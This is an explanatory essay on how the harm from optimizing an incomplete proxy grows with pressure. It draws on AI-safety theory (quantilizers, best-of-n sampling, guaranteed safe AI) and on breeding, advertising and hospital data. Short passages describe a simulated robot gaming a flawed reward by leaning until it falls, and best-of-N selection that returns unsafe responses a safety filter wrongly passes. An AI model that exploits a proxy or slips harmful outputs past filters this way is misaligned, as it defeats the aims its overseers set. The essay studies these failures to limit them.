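# How side effects grow as optimization gets stronger: proportional, threshold, tipping-point and extremal patterns

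## Omitted variables and the four shapes that harm can take

An optimizer is any person, institution or program that selects actions to raise a stated target. The target rarely contains everything that matters about the outcome, so raising it can damage what it leaves out. Examples of such side effects are easy to find, but it is harder to say how much damage a push twice as hard will do when a moderate push does little. The harm may grow in proportion to the push, begin only past some threshold, or jump to a new level and stay there after the push eases. Or the target may track what matters well enough under a moderate push but stop tracking it under an extreme one.

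A restaurant owner, for example, wants higher weekly takings and gets them by limiting how long a party may keep its table. The limit is two hours when optimization pressure, p, is 0, and each step of p shortens it by fifteen minutes, so it is one hour at p = 4. Takings are the proxy, U, which is the measured target that the owner raises. The true value, V, is everything that matters about how the restaurant is doing, and the error, X, is the gap between the two, so U = V + X. The condition of the staff is an omitted variable because it matters but takings don't measure it. The side-effect curve H(p) gives the harm to the staff at each level of pressure. U, V, X and H are all in hundreds of pounds a week so that the owner can add and subtract them.

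### Why an omitted variable suffers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave the standard statement of the problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, he wrote, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes this as likely when maximizing a target pushes it to values nobody would ordinarily encounter, but less obvious when the target only has to reach some plausible value.

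In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a formal model in which the damage occurs because the omitted variables compete with the proxy for a limited resource. In their example, a system recommends content to users, and its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only the first two. Users have finite attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four squared values at 100.

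Suppose the system starts with 1 on each of the two proxy attributes and 7 on each of the two omitted ones, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards the proxy raises the total at first, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If the system goes on to maximize the proxy, the proxy attributes rise to about 7.1 each, but the omitted ones fall to zero and the total drops to about 14.1, below where it started. The omitted attributes also lose more with each equal gain in the proxy. Raising both proxy attributes from 1 to 3 lowers the omitted pair by about 1.2 in all, going from 3 to 5 lowers it by another 2.8, and going from 5 to 7 lowers it by another 8.

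The general theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers far more than this example. It gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, total utility must not be able to stay above a fixed level while any single attribute goes to infinity in either direction, and the omitted attribute must have enough room to fall. The model also assumes that more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to gains that involve no such tradeoff, as when a restaurant owner raises takings by fixing a broken card reader, which takes nothing from the staff.

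### Proofs that hold relative to a model

The same question arises for AI systems with proofs of safety. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of designs called guaranteed safe AI. Each design has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof can therefore cover only what the model contains. If the model has no variable for the health of a river, the specification cannot limit damage to it, and the proof can succeed even if the river dies.

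Working software already has gaps of this kind. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers have a mathematical proof that it does not leak secrets. *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof assumes the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, and that the developers know it does not. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, through which an attacker works out a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it rules out leaks only through the channels in the model.

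Such proofs still have value. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann points to a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann directs the programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, that supports work on this approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the ARIA programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose and widened its work on mathematical tools instead. By May 2026, Ammann thought it less likely than before that countries would reach a timely agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

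She argues that as AI systems take over more of the search for proofs, what people still have to trust is increasingly the specifications and the assumptions around them. A forgotten variable is a gap in those specifications or assumptions, and better proof search does not help find it. How much the omission matters depends on how the harm grows as the system optimizes harder.

### The four patterns

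In the proportional pattern each added unit of pressure adds the same harm:

H = a·p

Each quarter of an hour cut from the table limit tires the restaurant's staff by the same amount. Even a small cut does some harm, and the harm doesn't suddenly get worse at any point.

In the threshold pattern the staff have some slack. Up to a pressure p₀ they absorb the extra work at no cost, and beyond it the harm rises steadily:

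H = b·max(0, p − p₀)

The expression max(0, p − p₀) is zero when pressure p is below the threshold p₀ and equals the excess when p is above it. If pressure falls back below p₀, the harm disappears.

A tipping point involves feedback. Suppose that at some pressure a few waiters resign. Those who remain have more tables each, so more of them resign, until the restaurant has a permanent shortage. Restoring the old table limit may not help, because the few waiters left cannot handle a workload that was bearable for a full team, and new recruits leave as fast as they arrive. Over a range of pressures, then, the system has two stable levels of harm, and which one it occupies depends on whether pressure has been rising or falling. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

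The extremal pattern concerns the link between the proxy and what it stands for. Suppose the staff share an optional service charge. Higher takings have always raised their pay, which made up for most of the extra strain, so the owner could reasonably treat takings as a sign that the staff were doing well. At a one-hour limit, guests who feel hurried refuse to pay the charge. Takings are still up, but they no longer indicate how the staff are doing. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give a very simple model of such a change, in which the gap between proxy and goal has one size up to some value of the proxy and another size beyond it. In the restaurant, the gap widens slightly with each step and then suddenly becomes large.

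The table below uses a = 2 for the proportional pattern, and b = 4 and p₀ = 2 for the threshold pattern. The tipping system jumps between pressures of 2 and 3 as pressure rises, and recovers only below 2, if at all. The extremal harm is 0.5 per unit of pressure up to a pressure of 3. The last column shows the harm after pressure has risen to 4 and returned to 2. For the extremal pattern, this entry assumes that the old relation returns, which the definition leaves open.

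| Pattern | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 | back to p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Tipping point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Extremal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 1 |

All four rows start at 0 and reach 8 at p = 4, so an owner who measured the harm only before the change and at a one-hour limit would get the same two numbers in every case. Drawing a straight line between them means assuming the proportional pattern, which the data don't support over the other three.

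The shape of the harm affects where the owner should stop, even though all four shapes reach the same total. Suppose each step adds 3 to weekly takings and that the harm to staff is the only thing takings leave out. Then U = 3p, the error X equals H(p), and the true value is V = 3p − H(p), measured from the starting point. At p = 4, V = 12 − 8 = 4 in all four cases. If the harm is proportional, V rises by 1 at every step, so the owner does best to go all the way to a one-hour limit. In the threshold case, V peaks at 6 when p = 2. In the tipping case, V is also 6 at p = 2 but falls to 1 at p = 3. In the extremal case, V climbs to 7.5 at p = 3 before dropping to 4. The takings are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in every case, so an owner who watches only the takings can't tell the four patterns apart.

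The threshold and tipping-point patterns differ even more when the owner retreats. Going from 4 back to 2 leaves the owner with V = 6 under the threshold pattern, but with V = 6 − 8 = −2 past a tipping point. The second result is worse than staying at 4 or never having changed the table limit.

### How the patterns combine

More than one of the four patterns can apply to the same system, because the first three describe how the omitted variable responds to pressure, while the extremal pattern describes how the proxy relates to what matters. If a wave of resignations breaks the link between takings and the health of the business, for example, the owner has both a tipping point and an extremal failure. The link can also break without such an event, as it does when guests stop paying the service charge. Manheim and Garrabrant, who treat extremal failure as one of four mechanisms by which optimizing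 a measure can spoil it, also note that the forms often occur together.

Real curves need not match any row of the table. The omitted attributes in the content-recommendation example decline slowly and then quickly, with no threshold or jump. Omitted variables can also respond differently to the same pressure. The staff may tire in proportion to the work while the kitchen makes no extra mistakes until its slack runs out. The total harm then rises steadily up to that threshold and faster after it.

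### Extrapolating from moderate pressure

Suppose the owner has tried p = 0, 1 and 2, recorded the harm each time, and wants to predict the harm at p = 4.

If the harm is proportional, the three readings are 0, 2 and 4, and a straight line through them gives the correct value, 8. Harm under moderate pressure then reliably predicts harm under strong pressure, so small experiments are very useful.

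In the extremal case the readings are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the same method gives 2 where the true figure is 8. A further reading of 1.5 at p = 3 makes matters worse, because it falls exactly on the line and makes the owner more confident in a forecast that is wrong by a factor of four. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency* that weak optimization may show no sign of the proxy breaking down, and that stronger optimization can then carry the system into a domain where it behaves very differently. A good fit at moderate pressure is evidence about strong pressure only if there is a separate reason to think the same relation holds there.

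With a threshold, the owner records zero harm three times and would forecast zero again. That forecast is badly wrong, but the owner can compensate by raising the pressure one step at a time. The owner then sees a harm of 4 at p = 3, can extend the new slope to forecast 8 at p = 4, and can undo the damage by returning to p = 2.

A tipping point gives the same three zeros. The step to p = 3 then brings the full harm of 8 at once, and going back to 2 does not remove it, so the step-by-step method that protects the owner from a threshold fails. The first three columns of the table are the same for a threshold and a tipping point, so taking those readings more precisely would not help the owner tell them apart. The owner would need different information, such as how many of the waiters are already looking for other jobs and what the rest would do if they left.

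## The case that harm grows in proportion to pressure

The best theoretical reason to expect harm to grow in proportion to pressure applies to optimizers that work by selection. The restaurant owner applied pressure by increasing a dose, but many optimizers take a pool of options and keep those with the highest proxy scores. They apply more pressure by keeping a smaller share of the pool. A simple counting argument shows that selection can raise the expected harm at most in proportion to this pressure.

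### Why selection can only multiply harm

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It ranks the options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximizer takes the option with the highest score. A quantilizer needs a starting distribution to pick from, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. With q = 0.1, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth of that distribution.

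The quantilizer never picks an option that ranks below the cut. The options above the cut have a total probability of q under the starting distribution, so one that started with probability d now has probability d/q. An option that straddles the cut ends up with a probability between 0 and d/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

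The limit on harm follows in one step. Expected harm is the sum, over all options, of each option's probability times the harm it does. If no option does negative harm, and no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, then the sum can't grow by more than that factor either:

expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) · expected harm before selection

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, states that the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the starting distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. If we measure optimization pressure as 1/q, the upper bound on H(p) is proportional to pressure.

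Best-of-n similarly limits how much expected harm can grow. AI developers use this method to get better answers from a language model by drawing n responses and keeping the one that a second model scores highest. A response with probability d can be chosen only if it appears in at least one of the n draws. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most n·d. So no response becomes more than n times likelier, and expected harm grows by a factor of at most n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the exact ratio, (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)/d, in a proof about how far best-of-n moves a model's outputs from the original distribution.

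If a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws, the chance of ending up with a harmful response under best-of-100 is at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%, just under the simple ceiling of 1% (100 × 1/10,000). Under best-of-1,000 it is at most 9.5%, against a ceiling of 10%. At n = 10,000 the worst case is 63%, while the ceiling has reached 100% and is no longer useful. The worst case therefore grows almost in proportion to n while harm is rare, and flattens as harm approaches certainty. Plotted against the logarithm of n instead, the same figures would curve sharply upwards.

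The worst case can occur. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that sample N responses, discard those a safety filter rejects, and return the highest-scoring one left. In one of its examples, there are only two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe. The filter wrongly passes the unsafe response and the scorer prefers it, so the system returns it whenever it appears among the N samples. This happens with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is the chance that a single sample is unsafe. Both the filter and the scorer are still accurate on average, because they go wrong only on a rare response. Checking their average accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem, but knowing ε would be enough to forecast it.

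Strong selection may also do much less harm than the ceiling allows. If the harmful options have mediocre proxy scores, a quantilizer with a small q drops them. A quantilizer reaches the ceiling when the harmful options rank at the very top, and even then the harm only doubles when 1/q doubles.

This is a strong argument against sudden harm, at least when the pressure comes from selecting from a fixed pool. Such selection can't start with no harm and end with a lot of it, as the threshold and tipping-point patterns do. If the starting distribution has zero expected harm and no option's harm is negative, then every option the optimizer could pick is harmless, however strongly it selects. If there is some harm at the start, measuring it once gives a ceiling on the harm at every higher level of pressure, without anyone having to test the dangerous levels.

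### What the ceiling depends on

The starting distribution has to be safe already. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, who will very likely get a good one even if they can't vouch for any particular apple. They also ask how anyone is supposed to estimate the expected error or decide what level of risk is acceptable, which is a serious practical difficulty. If harmful results occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, one appears on average in every 10,000 samples, so a developer needs several times that many samples to measure the rate with any confidence. If the true rate is 1 in 50, the chance of a harmful result under best-of-100 may be as high as 87%.

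A safety filter can lower the starting rate of harmful options, but some will get through. Wachi and colleagues show that keeping the final choices close to the filtered pool limits how much selection amplifies the remaining harmful options but doesn't remove them.

The limit on harm also depends on how the optimizer restricts its pressure. A quantilizer caps how much likelier each option can become, while other methods cap an average measure of how concentrated the choices have become. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound for these other methods that is considerably weaker than the quantilizer's. For example, if a harmful option starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 can raise it to at most 1 in 100. For a method with the same average concentration, the bound is about 1 in 10, because the method can stay within its average cap while making one rare option a thousand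 times likelier.

The proportional bound holds only if harm is never negative, meaning that no option does good that the proxy misses. Suppose that 99% of options do such good, worth 1 each, and the other 1% do harm worth 99 each, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful options have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those, and the average harm rises to 99. The bound, which is 100 times the original average, would still be zero. Carey extends Taylor's theorem with a term for this loss, which depends on the largest unnoticed benefit that any option can have. If benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only a quantilizer with q = 1, which copies the starting distribution, has any guarantee.

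Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. A system trained to maximize the proxy leaned so far that it fell over. In all three tasks, the maximizer did worse on the true aim than quantilizers trained on demonstrations. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. These small experiments support limiting the pressure, but they don't show how side effects grow as pressure increases, and the theory provides no guarantee for the hopping task.

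The ceiling on how much likelier a quantilizer can make a harm also depends on what counts as one choice. Suppose some harm requires five particular actions in a row, each with a 1 in 100 chance under the starting distribution. The whole sequence has a chance of 1 in 10 billion. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately with q = 0.1 can raise each chance to 1 in 10, and the chance of the sequence to 1 in 100,000. The sequence is then 100,000 times likelier, even though each action is only 10 times likelier. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The ceiling does hold if the optimizer draws complete plans and selects among them. Wachi and colleagues therefore restrict their results to complete, independently drawn sequences, which excludes methods that search step by step.

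I think the most important assumption for the shape of the curve is that each option does a fixed amount of harm, however often the optimizer picks it, and this list doesn't include it yet.

A navigation app that sends one driver down a village lane does almost no harm. If it sends every driver down the same lane, the lane jams, and each trip does far more harm than the first one did. The proof limits how often an option comes up, so it can't rule out harm that builds up across many choices.

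### Correlated traits in farm animals

Animal breeding offers a long record of selection on a proxy, along with a formula for the side effects. A breeder who keeps only the cows with the highest milk yield as parents will also change other traits, because some genes affect several traits at once. Breeders call the change in the unselected trait the correlated response. For selection on trait X, the expected change per generation in trait Y is:

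CR = i·h_X·h_Y·r_G·σ_PY

The selection intensity, i, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population average in trait X, in standard deviations. Only part of that difference is genetic. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences which parents pass on, and h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. Multiplying i by h_X gives the parents' genetic advantage in X, in genetic standard deviations. Multiplying that by the genetic correlation, r_G, gives the resulting genetic advantage or disadvantage in Y. The correlation is 1 if the same genes raise both traits in proportion, 0 if the two are genetically unrelated, and negative if genes that raise one tend to lower the other. Multiplying by h_Y and σ_PY, the standard deviation of Y as measured in the animals, then converts the result from genetic standard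 deviations into the units of Y.

Every term in the formula except the selection intensity, i, describes the population, so for one generation the side effect is proportional to i. Suppose milk yield has a heritability of 0.25, and Y is the number of days a cow takes to become pregnant again after calving. If Y has a heritability of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 60 days, and its genetic correlation with milk yield is 0.3, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8 days for each unit of i. The delay then grows by 3.2 days per generation if the breeder keeps the top 10% (i is about 1.76), and by 4.8 days if the breeder keeps the top 1% (i is about 2.67).

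Choosing ten times as strictly makes the side effect only about one and a half times as large, while the ceiling from counting rises tenfold, from 10 to 100. The side effect grows in proportion to the selection intensity, i, whereas the ceiling grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the fraction of animals selected. Selection intensity rises slowly because the very best animals in a normally distributed population are not far ahead of the very good ones.

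Harm of the kind this formula describes does occur in livestock breeding. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed more than 100 references on broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. They found problems with metabolism, reproduction and health, including leg disorders in fast-growing broilers and poorer fertility in high-yielding cows. Their explanation is that an animal has limited resources, so one bred to put more into production may have less left for everything else. Finite attention plays much the same role in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The review is good evidence that side effects are common, but it was designed to collect undesirable effects and didn't test whether they grew in proportion to selection pressure.

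Dairy breeders rank animals by an index, a weighted sum of several traits. In 2003 the main US index began to include fertility, measured by how readily a bull's daughters become pregnant. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle as a result of genomic selection* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that fertility, lifespan and udder health had declined in the breed. Their genetic trends went from close to zero to strongly favourable after breeders began to choose young animals by their DNA, even though selection for yield continued. The change to the index wasn't the only cause, since DNA testing made it much easier to select for traits with low heritability. But the recovery fits the linear account, in which a breeder can offset a steady unwanted response by giving the damaged trait enough weight.

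The prediction becomes less reliable over many generations because the terms that the formula treats as constants change. Selection makes some gene variants more common, and a variant that every animal carries no longer contributes to variation in either trait or to the correlation between them. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, showed that the genetic link between two traits can shift in this way, so that selecting upwards and selecting downwards produce side effects of different sizes. To keep using the straight line, a breeder has to re-estimate its slope every few generations.

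### Advertising on Pandora

An experiment on the music service Pandora varied the dose of advertising directly. Pandora earned money by interrupting free listening with audio ads. More ads bring in more revenue per hour of listening, but they may also drive listeners away. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept them there for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016.

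The experiment had nine treatment groups of about 1.8 million listeners each and a control group of 18 million who got the usual schedule. The treatment groups had three, four or six ad breaks per hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks that alternated between one ad and two. The table shows listening in the final month relative to a control-group average of 100. Its last column comes from the straight line that Goli and colleagues fitted to the data.

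| Breaks per hour × ads per break | Ads actually heard per hour | Hours listened | Straight-line value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.9 |
| 4 × 1 | 3.1 | 101.1 | 101.2 |
| 3 × 1.5 | 3.2 | 100.7 | 101.0 |
| 6 × 1 | 3.6 | 99.9 | 100.1 |
| 4 × 1.5 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 100.1 |
| 3 × 2 | 3.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 4 × 2 | 4.3 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| 6 × 1.5 | 4.3 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| 6 × 2 | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

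Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%, and no group was much more than half a percentage point away from a straight line. When Goli and colleagues added a quadratic or logarithmic term to the equation, its coefficient was small and statistically insignificant. It made little difference whether the ads ran as six breaks of one or three breaks of two, so the total number of ads per hour works well as a single measure of pressure.

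Goli and colleagues repeated the calculation for each month as if the experiment had ended there. Measured sensitivity to advertising was about three times as high at the end as in the first month, and it stabilized only after 12 to 15 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, also found that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize. A company that ran a one-month trial could find that harm rose in proportion to advertising and still underestimate it at every level by a factor of about three.

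Pandora also could not have measured the slope reliably from its ordinary records. When Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to the control group alone, their estimates of the loss per extra ad ranged from 3.5% to 11.5%. One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour, which makes it look as though fewer ads cause more listening.

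Reiley (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, registered the trial two years after it ended, with hours listened in the final month as the main outcome. So neither the registration nor the random assignment shows that the researchers chose this outcome before they saw the data. But the groups are so large and the pattern so regular that it is hard to see how the choice of outcome could have produced the straight line.

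Total listening can fall in proportion to the number of ads even if each listener leaves abruptly at a breaking point. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who didn't use Pandora at all in the final month, and each of them may have had such a breaking point. If breaking points are spread evenly across the range of ad loads, each added ad drives away about the same number of people, so the total falls steadily. This is a reason to expect proportional harm in large, varied populations, and to be less confident of it where everyone has much the same limit.

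The larger problem is that the experiment covered a narrow range. The schedules ran from 3 ads per hour to 12, but many slots went unfilled, and the experiment changed the ads only in the mobile app. Goli and colleagues describe the top group as receiving more than twice as many ads as the lowest, but that is true only if unfilled slots count. By their own averages, the top group heard 5.0 ads per hour and the lowest heard 2.7, a difference of 84%. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range. The fitted line gives a listening level of about 87 at 10 ads per hour, but no group heard close to that many. It reaches zero at about 52 ads per hour, and since listening can't fall below zero, the true relationship has to bend by that point at the latest. The data don't show where the bend begins.

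## The case that harm begins only past a threshold

Many systems can take a lot of pressure without harm because they have buffers, such as a hospital's spare beds or a body's ability to repair small injuries. At first, extra pressure only uses up the buffer, and harm begins when the buffer runs out.

### How buffers run out

Some buffers renew continually. Suppose the nurses on a ward can care properly for 30 patients a day, and each patient beyond that adds the same amount of missed care. Missed care then follows the threshold pattern with p₀ = 30, and a busy day doesn't reduce how many patients the nurses can care for properly the next day.

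Other buffers get used up. Suppose the same ward can also call on 20 overtime shifts, and each patient beyond 30 uses up one shift per day. The overtime lasts ten days with 32 patients and five days with 34. The number of patients at which harm begins now depends on how long the ward stays above 30. A manager who tried 32 patients for a week would find no harm, but over a month even 31 would be too many.

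In both cases the harm stays at zero while the buffer shrinks, so a manager has to watch the buffer itself, for example by counting the remaining overtime shifts.

Optimizers also tend to remove buffers, because slack usually adds nothing to the proxy. If a hospital's target is the number of patients treated per bed, an empty bed lowers its score. Suppose a ward has 6 units of slack and each step of optimization pressure adds 1 unit of work. If the slack stayed fixed, it would last six steps. If each step also cuts the slack by half a unit, it lasts only four, and harm then grows one and a half times as fast as it would have with fixed slack.

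### Crowded wards in Germany

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, looked for a threshold of this kind in hospital deaths. They describe several buffers that hospitals use at once. Planners typically aim for average occupancy of 85% to 90%, which leaves beds free for busy days. As a department fills up, managers ask for overtime, hire temporary staff and cancel planned admissions, while doctors and nurses work harder and prioritize the sickest patients. Eventually managers run out of admissions to cancel and staff to hire, but emergency patients keep arriving. Staff then cut corners even with seriously ill people, and stress impairs their memory and attention, so they make more mistakes.

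The study used records from 2004 and 2005 for 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six conditions with a high risk of death, such as stroke, pneumonia or a heart attack. The records name the department as well as the hospital, so the researchers could measure crowding in each patient's department.

Kuntz and colleagues estimated that a patient's risk of dying in the first week hardly changed with occupancy up to 92.5% and rose steeply beyond it. About 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above that level, and 541 of them died. The researchers attribute 78 of those deaths to high occupancy, which is one in seven of the deaths in that group and one in 55 of all deaths in the sample.

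The 92.5% occupancy level they call a "tipping point" is a threshold in the sense used here, because in their equation the risk starts to climb at that level without jumping. They did not test for hysteresis, in which a department would stay dangerous after occupancy falls.

Occupancy in this study mostly followed the demand for beds, and no optimizer set it. The result still matters to anyone who wants to run a hospital with fewer spare beds, and Kuntz and colleagues offer it to operations managers whose finance departments propose this.

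The shape of the harm also affects which remedies work. If two departments of equal size run at 86% and 98% occupancy, sharing patients brings both to 92%. Under the proportional pattern, total harm stays the same, because one department gets worse by as much as the other gets better. If harm begins only above a threshold of 92.5%, sharing removes it. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling the capacity of neighbouring hospitals would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths.

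They also compared two ways of adding 1% more capacity. Staffing the extra beds permanently would cost about €1.37 million per life saved. Calling in doctors and nurses only when a department passed the threshold, which happened on 4% of days, would cost €0.79 million per life saved. Both this comparison and the estimate for pooling assume that the threshold is real, so neither is further evidence for it.

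### Estimating the break

The method behind the figure of 92.5% is segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a break and estimates the position of the break along with the two slopes. Kuntz and colleagues predicted a patient's risk of dying on a given day from many variables, including this term for occupancy:

β₁·x + β₂·max(0, x − c)

Here x is the highest midnight occupancy the patient has experienced so far, and c is the occupancy at which the slope changes. The slope is β₁ below c and β₁ + β₂ above it. The β₂ term is the threshold formula, and the β₁ term allows for some harm below the threshold.

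Standard software can estimate the slopes once c is fixed, so the researchers tried each whole percentage from 85% to 98% and got the best fit at 92%. A finer search gave 92.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 96.0%.

The researchers used the highest occupancy during each patient's stay because the average would have created a false threshold. An average over two nights varies more than an average over seven, so patients with short stays are more likely to have very high or very low averages. Patients who die early also have short stays, so deaths would cluster at both extremes even if crowding had no effect.

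Above the break, each extra percentage point of occupancy was associated with about 34 more deaths per 100,000 patient-days. For patients past the break, peak occupancy averaged 95.8%, which is 3.3 points above the break and implies about 110 extra deaths per 100,000 patient-days. Over the sample's 71,510 patient-days past the break, that rate gives about 80 extra deaths, close to the study's figure of 78.

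Below the break, the estimated slope was 0.7 deaths per 100,000 patient-days for each point of peak occupancy. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3 deaths, and there were almost seven times as many patient-days below the break as above it. If the true slope were 3, lowering peak occupancy by ten points on all the days below the break would prevent about 150 deaths, nearly twice the 78 that the study attributes to crowding above it. At the best estimate of 0.7, it would prevent 34.

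When Kuntz and colleagues followed patients for 14 days instead of seven, the slope below the break became statistically significant, though it was less than a tenth of the slope above. The study therefore gives good evidence that crowding becomes much more dangerous around 92%, but weaker evidence that it is harmless below that level.

### Other explanations for the break

When a department is full, doctors may send the healthier patients home early. The remaining patients are then sicker on average, so more of them die even if crowding harms nobody. Kuntz and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they kept discharged patients in the data as if they had survived in hospital until day seven. Second, they modelled discharge and death together, using two things that affect discharge but, they assume, not the risk of death: whether the day was a Sunday, and how many other patients the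 department sent home that day. With the second method, they estimated the break at 92.4%. Their assumption is questionable because a department might discharge many people on days when it is struggling to care for the rest.

Another possibility is that sicker patients cause the crowding. A severe outbreak of pneumonia could fill the beds with people sicker than their records show. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the month of the year, but a monthly adjustment can miss an outbreak that lasts two weeks.

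They also had no daily staffing figures. They argue that if crowding leads to staff shortages, the shortages are part of how crowding kills, so occupancy is still the root cause. That is right, but if staff are away for some other reason in a week when the beds happen to be full, the shortage is a rival explanation for the deaths.

The 92.5% figure is a percentage of the highest number of patients a department had at any midnight. The researchers used that peak as the department's capacity because reliable bed counts for each department were not available. A department that peaked at 40 patients reaches 92.5% with 37. If one unusual night had raised the peak to 44, the department would have needed 41 patients to reach 92.5%, even if nothing else about it was different. A hospital that measures occupancy against its official number of beds therefore can't simply adopt 92.5% as its limit.

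### What a fitted break can establish

Segmented regression finds a best breakpoint even in data that have no threshold. Suppose harm is exactly p², a smooth curve, and someone measures it at many evenly spaced points from p = 0 to p = 10. The best pair of lines meets at p = 5 and accounts for 99.6% of the variation in harm, compared with 93.8% for a single line. The break falls at 5 only because that is the middle of the range, and it would move to 10 if the measurements ran up to 20. Refitting the lines over a different range is therefore a useful check, since a real threshold should stay roughly where it was.

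A broken line that fits better than a straight one shows that the relationship bends, but researchers must also compare it with smooth curves to show that the bend is a corner. Kuntz and colleagues used a procedure that could place up to nine breaks, one at each tenth of the distribution of peak occupancy, and it selected a single break at the 90th percentile. A smoothed version with a break in the same place fitted slightly worse. This favours a corner, but the evidence rests on about 78 extra deaths, which is not many for telling a sharp corner from a quick bend.

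Searching for a break also makes it harder to test whether one exists. If the true relationship is a straight line, there is no break to locate, and trying many positions makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance. Ordinary significance tests don't fully account for this, but the Davies test does. Kuntz and colleagues used an ordinary test and got a p-value of 0.002, which is probably low enough to remain significant after correcting for the search.

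Even a well-established break does not explain why the slope changes. The same two lines could appear because a buffer ran out or because an outbreak brought in sicker patients.

### When every unit has its own threshold

The German analysis allowed each department its own general level of mortality but assumed the same threshold for all of them. The confidence interval from 88.9% to 96.0% reflects uncertainty about that shared threshold and doesn't measure how much thresholds differ between departments. If they do differ, pooling the departments can hide their individual thresholds.

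Suppose a large number of departments have thresholds spread evenly from 80% to 100%, and in each one harm rises by b for every point past its own threshold. At an occupancy of p, a share (p − 80)/20 of the departments are past their thresholds, by (p − 80)/2 points on average. Multiplying the two and then multiplying by b gives the average over all departments:

average harm = b(p − 80)²/40

| Occupancy | Departments past their own threshold | Average harm |
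|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0 |
| 85% | 25% | 0.6b |
| 90% | 50% | 2.5b |
| 95% | 75% | 5.6b |
| 100% | 100% | 10b |

Each department's harm curve has a sharp corner, but the average is a smooth quadratic curve, like p². Segmented regression on data from 80% to 100% would therefore put a break at 90%, or at 87.5% if no department ever went above 95%. A manager who took 90% as a safe limit would leave half the departments past their own thresholds, and the most fragile would already be suffering a harm of almost 10b.

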